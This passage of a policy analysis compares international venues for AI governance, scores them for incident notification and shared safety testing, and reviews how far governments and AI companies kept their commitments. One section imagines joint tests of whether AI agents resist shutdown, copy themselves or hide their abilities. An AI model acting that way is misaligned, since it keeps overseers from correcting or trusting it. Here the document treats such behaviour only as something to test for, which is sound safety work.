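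The second venue helped states that wanted a ban, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Russia's absence later weakened the mine ban. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, left it in 2025 and 2026 because they wanted mines for their defence.

Overlap between institutions has been more useful in work on frontier AI. The United States rejects a UN role in governing AI but takes part in the Evaluation network. China is outside the network but votes on AI standards at ISO. If a single organisation did all this work, a refusal by either government could stop much more of it.

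Spreading talks across many institutions leads to duplication. A study by Geith and colleagues (2025), which Guey and colleagues cite, covered more than a hundred AI governance institutions and found only a weak division of labour among them. The Carnegie Endowment warns that overlapping bodies leave gaps and make it harder to hold governments accountable. A minister criticized in one meeting can point to another where the subject is supposedly under discussion. The same few officials also have to prepare for both meetings.

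On balance, a second body is a useful fallback when it has different members, a different voting rule or a different task, but it is mostly a burden when the same officials meet under the same rules to write another set of principles. Before starting one, its supporters should say what would make them give up on the first. For autonomous weapons, they could announce now that they will take the draft elsewhere if the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have not agreed by the end of 2028.

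A threat to go ahead without the holdouts would carry less weight in talks on verified limits for frontier AI. A treaty without the United States and China would leave out most of the world's AI computing power, so neither would have much to fear from staying out. For incident reporting, though, willing states can agree on a format and start warning one another without waiting for either government.

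## Choosing a venue by legitimacy and reach

States that want to warn one another about AI incidents or compare safety tests have to choose a venue for arranging this. The venue with the most members is often too slow or too public, and the one with the best specialists may leave out a state whose cooperation is essential. The choice depends on which of these weaknesses matters least for the task.

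### The venues side by side

The ratings for technical depth, confidentiality and speed are judgements based on what each venue has done so far.

| Venue | States covered | United States and China both take part? | How it decides | Technical depth | Confidentiality | Speed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue | 163 delegations in 2026 | Both may attend, but the US objects to the forum | Co-chairs write a summary | Low | Low | One meeting a year | None |
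| Evaluation network | About 35 | US only | Informal agreement | High | Moderate | Months | None |
| OECD | 38, or 44 with the Global Partnership on AI | US only | Consensus | Moderate | Moderate | Months to years | Mostly non-binding |
| WAICO | 38 signatories | China only | Council | Untested | Untested | Untested | A treaty, but no rules on AI systems yet |
| AI summits | About 118 in New Delhi | Yes | Host drafts, states choose whether to sign | Low, apart from the Safety Report | Low | One every 6 to 16 months | None |
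| ISO/IEC | Dozens of national bodies | Yes | Two-thirds vote | High | Moderate | About three years | Voluntary unless a law adopts the standard |
| Unofficial dialogues | Experts from a few countries | Experts from both | Participants agree on a text | High | High | Days to months | None |
| US–China channel | 2 | Yes | Agreement between the two governments | Unknown | High | Meant to be prompt, not yet working in mid-November | Political promise |

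Four of the eight venues reliably include both leading AI powers, but each has a serious drawback. ISO and the IEC are slow, unofficial dialogues have no authority, the summits do little technical work, and the direct channel between the two powers is closed to everyone else. The OECD is slightly more open to China than its membership suggests, because it gives China, Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa "Key Partner" status. But Pouget and colleagues thought it unlikely that China could become an equal partner there.

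### The arithmetic of reach

A total of 163 delegations equals about 84% of the UN's 193 members. The evaluation network's ten members are nine states and the EU. One of the nine, France, is also among the EU's 27 states, so the network covers 35 states (8 + 27). The last column below uses the UN Scientific Panel's figures for the 500 largest known AI clusters and counts only the American and Chinese shares.

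| Venue | States counted | Share of UN members | American and Chinese computing power included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue | 163 delegations | 84% | 90% if both engage |
| New Delhi summit | 89 signatories | 46% | 90% |
| OECD | 38 members | 20% | 75% |
| WAICO | 38 signatories | 20% | 15% |
| Evaluation network | 35 states | 18% | 75% |
| US–China channel | 2 states | 1% | 90% |

WAICO and the evaluation network include almost the same number of states, but WAICO's members have far more people. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that WAICO's first 37 members have nearly half of the world's people and territory. Adding up national populations gives a lower figure of about 40% of the world's people, compared with roughly 14% for the network. The network's members have more computing power because they include the United States.

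Kenya is the only country in both groups, so WAICO's 37 named signatories and the network's 35 states total 71 countries. These countries hold at least 90% of the known computing power. About 122 UN members belong to neither group. A proposal that both groups accepted would therefore reach most frontier developers but fewer than two fifths of governments.

These counts measure different kinds of involvement:

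- **Attendance is not membership.** The 163 delegations took on no duties by going to Geneva, and nearly 30 of the countries in New Delhi did not sign the declaration.
- **Signature is not ratification.** Some of WAICO's 38 signatories may still need approval at home.
- **Membership through the EU is not capacity.** Most of the 27 EU states have no testing institute of their own in the network. Counted by bodies that could join a test, the network has ten members.

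### A method for choosing

1. Write the task in one sentence, including what should exist at the end.
2. List what the task cannot do without. Two or three items are usually enough, and everything else is a preference.
3. Discard every venue that lacks any item on the list, however good it is otherwise.
4. Give each preference a weight, score the remaining venues from 0 to 3, then multiply and add.
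5. Change the weight that seems least certain. If the winner changes, plan to use both venues.
6. Name a second venue to supply what the first one lacks.

In 2024, Pouget and colleagues rated three organisations as possible hosts for a yearly report on advanced AI. Their four criteria were competence, independence, robustness against political and commercial disputes, and global inclusiveness.

| Candidate | Competent | Independent | Robust | Globally inclusive |
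|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes (now the evaluation network) | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The International Science Council is a non-governmental body that links national and international scientific organisations. It is less politically contentious than the other two, but much of its funding comes project by project.

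Pouget and colleagues wrote that a host must, "as an absolute minimum", involve the countries most active in developing and deploying advanced AI. China is one of these countries, but it was not a full participant in either the network or the OECD. They kept both on the list with a lower rating for inclusiveness. They should have either removed both, leaving the Science Council, or described China's involvement as a preference. A planner has to decide which criteria are requirements before scoring venues, because high scores on other criteria can hide the failure to meet a requirement.

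The ratings are also out of date. The network has since completed three joint tests, so its competence is less uncertain. Its "strong" rating for robustness now looks too high, because the network dropped "safety" from its name after the American government changed its priorities.

### A middle power seeking incident notification

Suppose that Australia, after the Medicare breach, wants other governments to warn it promptly when an AI agent has broken into an Australian system. A venue for this needs to include a government with authority over a frontier developer, officials who can receive a warning on any day of the year, and Australia itself.

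The Global Dialogue and the summits are unsuitable because they last only a few days at a time. Unofficial dialogues have no authority over developers. ISO and the IEC can write a reporting format but don't pass on warnings. The US–China channel doesn't include Australia and would probably be too narrow to cover the Medicare breach, which Services Australia had rated as low impact. Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026) reported that the United States had proposed the channel for incidents at the level of national security. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital.

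The evaluation network, the OECD and WAICO remain. WAICO stays in because any state can join and China can give orders to Chinese developers.

| | Weight | Evaluation network | OECD | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the home states of frontier developers | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Has staff who can assess a technical warning | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Has already worked on incident reports | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
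| **Weighted total** | | **24** | **22** | **4** |

The network narrowly wins with 24 points, but if the weight on earlier work rises from 2 to 3, the OECD gets 25 and the network stays at 24. Because such a small change reverses the result, there is reason to use both. Australia could ask the OECD for its reporting format and ask the institutes in the network to name the people who will send and receive the reports. Paul Triolo, an adviser on Chinese technology policy interviewed by VOA about the US–China channel, also thought that technical staff for such work could be based in existing AI safety institutes.

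No venue can replace domestic laws that require AI companies to report incidents, as Triolo also pointed out. Even a firm duty between states may not be enough. Staiger's *After MC14* reports that members at the World Trade Organization's (WTO) ministerial conference in March 2026 complained of a chronic failure to submit the notifications that WTO rules require. Staiger, the WTO's chief economist, has no obvious reason to exaggerate this problem. Australia should therefore seek a direct promise from Washington while it works through the other two venues, and ask for a published count of warnings sent and received.

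The same task has a different answer for Brazil, which is not in the evaluation network, so the network fails the third requirement. That leaves the OECD far ahead, because Brazil belongs to the Global Partnership on AI, and no reasonable change of weights puts WAICO first. WAICO is still a sensible second venue, since Brazil has signed its agreement and could use it to ask for warnings about Chinese models.

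### A group seeking common tests for loss of control

Suppose Canada, Singapore and the United Kingdom want shared tests of whether an AI agent will resist a shutdown, copy itself or hide its abilities. They need specialists who can try the tests on real models, and a way to revise the tests at least once a year, because agents change quickly.

The Global Dialogue, the summits and the OECD don't run models. WAICO has no testing programme yet, and an ISO standard takes too long. The US–China dialogue might take up testing, as Bessent has proposed, but the three countries would not be part of it. That leaves the evaluation network or an unofficial dialogue whose participants work at testing laboratories.

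| | Weight | Evaluation network | Unofficial dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models and computing power | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Governments likely to use the results | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Experts from both the United States and China | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| **Weighted total** | | **24** | **14** |

This result is much harder to overturn. Doubling the weight on American and Chinese participation from 2 to 4 raises the dialogue's score to 20, still below the network's 24, and a weight of 5 raises it to 23. The dialogue wins only when the weight reaches 6, so the group would have to care more about including Chinese experts than about being able to run the tests.

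The answer also changes if the group treats Chinese participation as essential rather than preferable. That rules out the network and leaves the dialogue as the only venue. The group should ask whether a test would still be useful if Chinese developers ignored it. A test for loss of control would be, because the institutes could use it on American models and on any Chinese model they can download.

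The network is therefore the right place to start, and its members already plan to work on AI agents next. The natural second venue is an unofficial dialogue, whose Chinese participants could repeat the public part of a test in their own laboratories and report where the instructions were unclear.

The scores in both examples are debatable, and a planner who disagrees with one should change it. Finding out which disagreements would change the decision matters more than the totals.

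### Does wide membership cost effectiveness?

A common view is that large bodies are legitimate but ineffective, while small ones get things done at the expense of legitimacy.

Research on international organisations supports only part of this view. Tallberg and Zürn (2019), like Scharpf, treat legitimacy as a matter of how a body's audience sees it. In *The Legitimacy and Legitimation of International Organizations*, they expect it to depend on both procedures and results. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) tested this with a survey experiment in four countries, reported in *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations*. People read descriptions of bodies that deal with economics, climate or security and then rated them. Fair and open procedures and good results both raised their confidence.

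A body that admits everyone but achieves nothing can therefore lose legitimacy. However, the respondents were members of the public, and governments may judge differently because a foreign ministry probably cares more than the average citizen about having its own seat.

*Decision-Making in International Organizations* (2022), by Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues, compared how much policy 30 organisations produced between 1980 and 2011, and found that those relying more on majority voting produced more. This suggests that consensus rules cause part of the slowness people blame on large memberships. But the study counted decisions, and an organisation can pass many texts without solving the problem.

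Staiger found a similar distinction among WTO members. He heard nobody argue for giving up consensus, which members see as a guarantee of equality. But many accepted that the way it now works has led to delay and mistrust, and that willing groups will negotiate elsewhere if they can't make progress at the WTO. His evidence comes from one conference, but it is consistent with the autonomous weapons talks.

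Majority voting does not always help either, because a powerful state that cannot veto a text can still put pressure on the voters. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has 176 members and can take decisions by majority. It approved draft rules on greenhouse gas emissions from ships in April 2025, but that October its members adjourned the talks on adopting them without agreeing how to proceed, as PortNews' *Panama's IMO chief wins 24-6 council vote for second term in London* (2026) recounts. They voted 57 to 49 to adjourn, after the United States had threatened visa restrictions and port fees against governments that supported the rules.

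The Montreal Protocol shows that a treaty with wide membership can work. It began with 24 countries and the European Community in 1987. Every UN member has since joined, and the treaty has ended nearly all production of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Wide membership worked because the treaty set different requirements for different states, giving poorer countries more time and, later, money to replace the chemicals. It also worked because a few companies made most of the chemicals and expected to develop substitutes.

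Adding states to talks on AI safety therefore makes agreement much harder when every member has a veto, but not when the body votes or only gives advice. The new members' role also matters. The network would gain little legitimacy in Africa from ten more governments that only listen.

### Combining venues in sequence

No venue has every advantage, so a planner can use several in turn. Usually, a small group does the technical work first and a larger body then endorses it. This happened with AI in 2019, when the OECD adopted its AI Principles in May and the G20, which includes China, India and Russia, adopted principles drawn from them a month later. China thus accepted language at the G20 that it had no vote on at the OECD. The principles were general and committed states to little, so they were easier to agree on than a safety test would be.

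In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom used a mathematical model to explain why starting with a few states can work. If all states negotiate at once, the least willing weaken the agreement to a level they can accept. If the most willing begin and admit others later, the newcomers have to accept the existing standard, so cooperation ends up deeper. The model assumes that outsiders eventually want to join, which is plausible for a useful warning system but doubtful for limits on frontier AI.

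Common tests for loss of control could follow this sequence:

1. The evaluation network writes guidance on testing agents. Its last guidance took about seven months, so a draft could be ready early in 2027.
2. Chinese and other outside laboratories try the public part, and an unofficial dialogue discusses why their results differ.
3. A national standards body proposes the text to ISO and the IEC as a technical specification, which gives China a vote.
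4. The UN's Scientific Panel assesses how much the tests can show, and governments refer to that assessment at a later Global Dialogue.

For the last step, the UN already has a model in its scientific committee on atomic radiation. Pouget and colleagues explain that only 31 countries have scientists on the committee. Governments provide data and comment on drafts but don't approve them. The General Assembly then acknowledges the reports in its resolutions. Pouget and colleagues doubt the model would work as well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions. The model suits a narrow report on test methods better than one on AI in general.

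Talks on incident notification should start in the larger forum, because a warning works only if the receiving state uses the same terms. The 2027 Dialogue could agree on what counts as an incident and how to describe its severity, and smaller groups could then decide who receives the warnings.

A sequence can also begin with two governments, provided they write down what they agree. Even Bessent's accounts of the Shenzhen understanding on military AI differ. In one, the understanding covers only major operations, while in the other, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), it covers "any military decisions" that AI makes. Other states can't endorse the understanding until Washington and Beijing publish one text.

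### When other states receive a finished decision

Starting with a small group of states has a political drawback, because most governments see the text only when it is too late to change it. For example, about 30 governments had written the Financial Action Task Force's standards against money laundering when, in 2005, the Security Council urged every UN member to apply them. Many of the governments that had to comply had taken no part in writing them. A safety standard for AI depends more on consent, because it has no equivalent of the task force's blacklist to enforce it.

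Pouget and colleagues saw the same danger for scientific reports. If the UN relied on a single outside report for its view of advanced AI, some member states might feel excluded and reject the result. They suggested a written agreement in which the UN asks for the report as one contribution to its work. The UN and the body producing the report could also give each other observer status and share some advisers. These steps would let the wider membership decide what the report should address before a small group writes it.

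The objection is weaker when outsiders can check the work. A government that distrusts a published test can run it again or hire someone who will. The British government's 2006 Stern Review on the economics of climate change influenced UN work without any formal arrangement, because it was good. The objection is much stronger when the work imposes a duty or a limit. A state that must report incidents within 24 hours has to find staff to do so, and it has good reason to resent a deadline that ten richer countries chose.

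The small group can reduce the problem by leaving some decisions to other states. For tests, these states could choose the languages and everyday situations in which an agent must behave safely. For incident reports, they could add examples of harm that matter to them and set the deadline for countries with few staff. Both texts should have a fixed revision date so that states that join late can still change them.

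All this takes time, and a small group under pressure will be tempted to skip it. The group can save time by recording disagreements instead of resolving them. The interim version of the International AI Safety Report included a short dissent from Ireland's adviser, who found its tone "excessively negative", and the report still came out before the Seoul summit.

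## Telling whether engagement has deepened

After a few meetings, a convener has to decide whether the talks are worth continuing. Talks have depth when they lead governments to do things they would not otherwise have done, such as sharing information, changing how they test AI at home, warning one another, or keeping a promise. Meetings, attendance and declarations can all increase for years without any of this. The New Delhi summit drew about four times as many countries as Bletchley Park, but its declaration contained no concrete commitments.

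### Six signs of depth

| Sign | Where the data would come from | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Governments share information that was not public | Private interviews with delegates after each meeting | A state can hand over old or carefully selected results |
| Members adopt shared methods at home | Laws, test reports, interviews with the officials who use them | The government might have made the change anyway |
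| Members send and answer warnings | Logs kept by both sides, compared with known incidents | Zero can mean silence or a quiet year, and trivial warnings inflate the count |
| Members keep promises by the deadline | Independent trackers and outside audits | Easy promises score well, and a promise can change after someone makes it |
| Texts become more specific | A count of actions with a named actor and a date in each text | A precise promise can concern something unimportant |
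| Contacts continue during a quarrel | Dates of calls and meetings in the months after a dispute | A side may keep attending only for the publicity |

To check for the first sign, the convener can ask each delegate to name one thing they learned that they couldn't have read elsewhere. The code and logs that three institutes exchanged during the 2024 joint test would count, unlike a score that was already online.

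Checking for the second sign also requires interviews, because a government can cite a text without acting on it. In 2010, World Health Organization members adopted a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad. Eleven months later, researchers asked informed people in four high-income countries what had changed, and most saw no significant change in policy or regulation as a direct result of the code. They gave much the same answer four years after adoption, according to *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment*.

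Warnings are hard to judge when there are few incidents, but the organisers can send an unannounced test message and time the reply. This would also be a sensible first check on the channel between Washington and Beijing.

### What companies did after the Seoul summit

Independent groups have closely tracked one promise from the AI summits, made by companies rather than governments. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised that by the Paris summit in February 2025 they would publish frameworks explaining how they would assess and limit severe risks. Four more developers joined later.

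The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, published grades for them nine days after the deadline. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Six had not: the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu), Inflection AI, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts those two as failures, for a total of eight.

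Publishing a framework is also the easiest part of the promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%. The standard is deliberately demanding, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company kept 18% of its promise.

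The findings on wording are more useful to someone checking promises. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. Several measured their risk against what competitors were doing, so standards could fall across the industry without anyone breaking a promise. Companies mostly addressed loss of control by describing research they hoped to do.

Stelling and colleagues assessed only documents, which can differ from a company's conduct. xAI had promised to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits. Its draft framework had also set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in hacking. The final framework, published a month after Grok 4's release, omitted them.

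Companies can also change their promises while someone is tracking them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, and five of them are newer than the one that scored 34%. Anyone tracking a promise should therefore keep a copy of its original wording.

Rankings also depend on the method. Meta scored one point above Google DeepMind in this study, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI staff wrote the study, and SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. They disclose this and publish the reasons for every score.

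*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, based on what the companies had publicly disclosed about their behaviour. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83.3%. But a company that protects its models well without disclosing it would lose points. This may partly explain the finding in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update from Yoshua Bengio's team, that companies did worst on securing model weights and best on measures such as watermarking.

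Outside reviewers could check what companies keep private. Anthropic and G42 have promised to commission reviews of whether they follow their own frameworks, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). Deadlines also help. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that six American companies had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The companies only "aim" to have a board committee meet to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, so missing that date would be harder to call a breach.

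### How the G7 scores itself so well

Since 1996, the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has checked whether G7 members keep their summit promises. Its volunteers rely on public documents and news reports. They give each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite of what it promised, then convert the average to a percentage. If every member complied partially, the average would be 0 and the score 50%.

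van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, assessed 20 of the 148 commitments from the 2025 summit in Canada. The average was 80%. Two of the 20 were specifically about AI, one on helping small businesses adopt it and the other on using it in energy systems. Both scored 88%, because six of the eight members (the seven countries and the EU) complied fully and two partly.

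Digital subjects have a slightly weaker record over the longer term. *G7 France*, a publication for the 2026 summit, gives an average of 74% for the 22 digital commitments the group has assessed, compared with 78% for all subjects. Recent scores are higher, including 94% for 2024.

We can learn almost nothing about AI safety from these scores. Scott's *G7 France* counts 70 commitments on digital technology in 2025, about 47 of which (just over 67%) concerned AI. The researchers tested two of these, and neither dealt with dangerous models. They choose which commitments to test based on the host's priorities and the subjects with the most commitments. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) points out that leaders mostly ignored the governance of advanced AI that year, although the G7 had pioneered a code of conduct for it.

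The method also can't show that the summit caused anything. A government that was already subsidising AI for small businesses could get full marks by continuing. A convener who borrows the three-point scale should also ask, for each promise, whether the government would have done the same thing without the talks.

### What 224 studies of treaties found

Binding agreements don't reliably work either. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties and pooled the results of the 82 stronger ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable benefit overall.

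Some treaties may even do harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, and was linked to more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences if they ignore the treaties.

The researchers also compared ways of holding states to a treaty. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's bodies, was associated with better results; complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not. This is a problem for AI diplomacy, which relies heavily on transparency measures such as the company reports under the Hiroshima process. Publishing the six signs above would help a convener decide what to do next, but the evidence gives little reason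 to expect publication alone to change a government's behaviour.

For companies, enforcement is starting to come from national and regional law. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Talks between states could therefore achieve more by getting similar duties into domestic law than by adding another round of reporting.

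There are several reasons for caution in applying these results to AI:

- **Different agreements.** The studies cover treaties among more than two countries. Most AI commitments are non-binding, and the incident channel has only two parties.
- **Averages hide successes.** The Montreal Protocol worked well, although environmental treaties showed no overall benefit.
- **Cause and effect.** States may accept sanctions mainly when they already intend to comply. Enforcement would then be partly a sign of commitment and not its cause.
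- **Gaps in the research.** Few of the world's 250,000 treaties have had a rigorous evaluation, so some of the missing benefits may be missing studies.

The type of problem matters as well. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that each member of a trade agreement gives something and gets something back. Human rights treaties have no such exchange, because one government gains little when another treats its own citizens better. Incident warnings resemble trade, since a state that stops sending them may stop receiving them. A state's promise to regulate its own developers is closer to a human rights treaty when the harm they might cause would stay within its borders, and closer to a disarmament treaty when the harm could spread to other countries. Every state in a disarmament treaty has an interest in the others' compliance, which is why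 inspection matters so much in those treaties.

### A worked example: a dialogue after two years

Suppose a group of governments has held a yearly dialogue on AI safety, with technical meetings in between. After two years, attendance has risen from 18 delegations to 30. All three declarations call for "safe and trustworthy AI" in nearly the same words. At the first meeting members promised to compare test results, but nobody has shared any. An assessor interviews the delegates, reads the texts and finds the following:

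| Sign | Finding | Suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New information | Delegates can't name anything they learned that was not public | Stop |
| Methods adopted at home | Two members use the group's definition of an incident in draft rules, and their officials say they took it from the dialogue | Continue |
| Warnings | None, although three members had incidents that fitted the definition | Change |
| Promises kept | One of four, a list of contacts | Change |
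| More specific texts | No new action or date since the first declaration | Change |
| Contacts during a quarrel | Technical staff from two members kept talking through a trade dispute | Continue |

Attendance isn't in the table because it doesn't help decide between the three answers. The 12 new delegations may have come because they value the talks, or because attending is easy.

The dialogue should continue in a different form. Both positive findings come from technical work, while the ministers' declarations have produced nothing new. The group could cancel the next declaration and spend the money on the technical meetings.

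The assessor still has to find out why nobody shared test results. The delegates may come from foreign ministries that have no results to share, the results may be too sensitive, or the governments may not want to cooperate. A small experiment would help distinguish these explanations. Each member with a testing institute could run the same public questions on the same downloadable model and send the others its scores and logs within six months. Nobody would have to reveal a secret. If the institutes do this, the original plan was probably too ambitious or involved the wrong people. If they refuse, lack of will is the most likely explanation, and the yearly meeting should end. The members could keep the contact list and the shared definition, which need almost no upkeep.

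The group should write down the deadline and the consequence before the experiment starts. Otherwise, organisers who have already put two years into the dialogue will be tempted to allow another year.

### Trust that no indicator catches

Many diplomats would say that an assessment like this misses the main benefit of talks, which is trust. People who have met several times are more likely to believe each other in a crisis, but crises are rare, so this benefit may not show for years. This view has some support. *Labor clauses in trade agreements*, which examines how such clauses affect working conditions, argues that permanent bodies for cooperation give officials a place to share information and get to know one another. Hoffman also interprets his results as evidence that treaties work through socialisation, meaning that governments absorb shared expectations by negotiating together. He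 writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that effects were largest around the time of signing and much smaller after ratification.

But if trust matters, it should eventually change what people do, often in small ways before any crisis. An official might call a counterpart before issuing a critical statement, or an institute might share the results of a test that went badly. Replies that used to take weeks might take hours. An assessor could detect much of this using the first, third and sixth signs, if they ask the people involved instead of relying on public documents.

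Relations between the American and Chinese militaries give some support to both views. Earlier official contact did not build enough trust to keep direct talks going after the 2022 dispute, but unofficial dialogues later helped restart them. The trust that remained among experts did show in what the governments did, though only after more than a year.

How long to wait for results should depend on the resources the talks use. A yearly meeting of twenty experts uses few, so it can be given several years. Pugwash had been running for six years before the test ban treaty. A yearly meeting of ministers takes up far more of the time that small governments have for AI, so it should show results sooner. In either case, if participants say that trust is growing, the convener can ask them to predict one thing the other side will do in the next year that it would not do now, and then check whether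 it happened.
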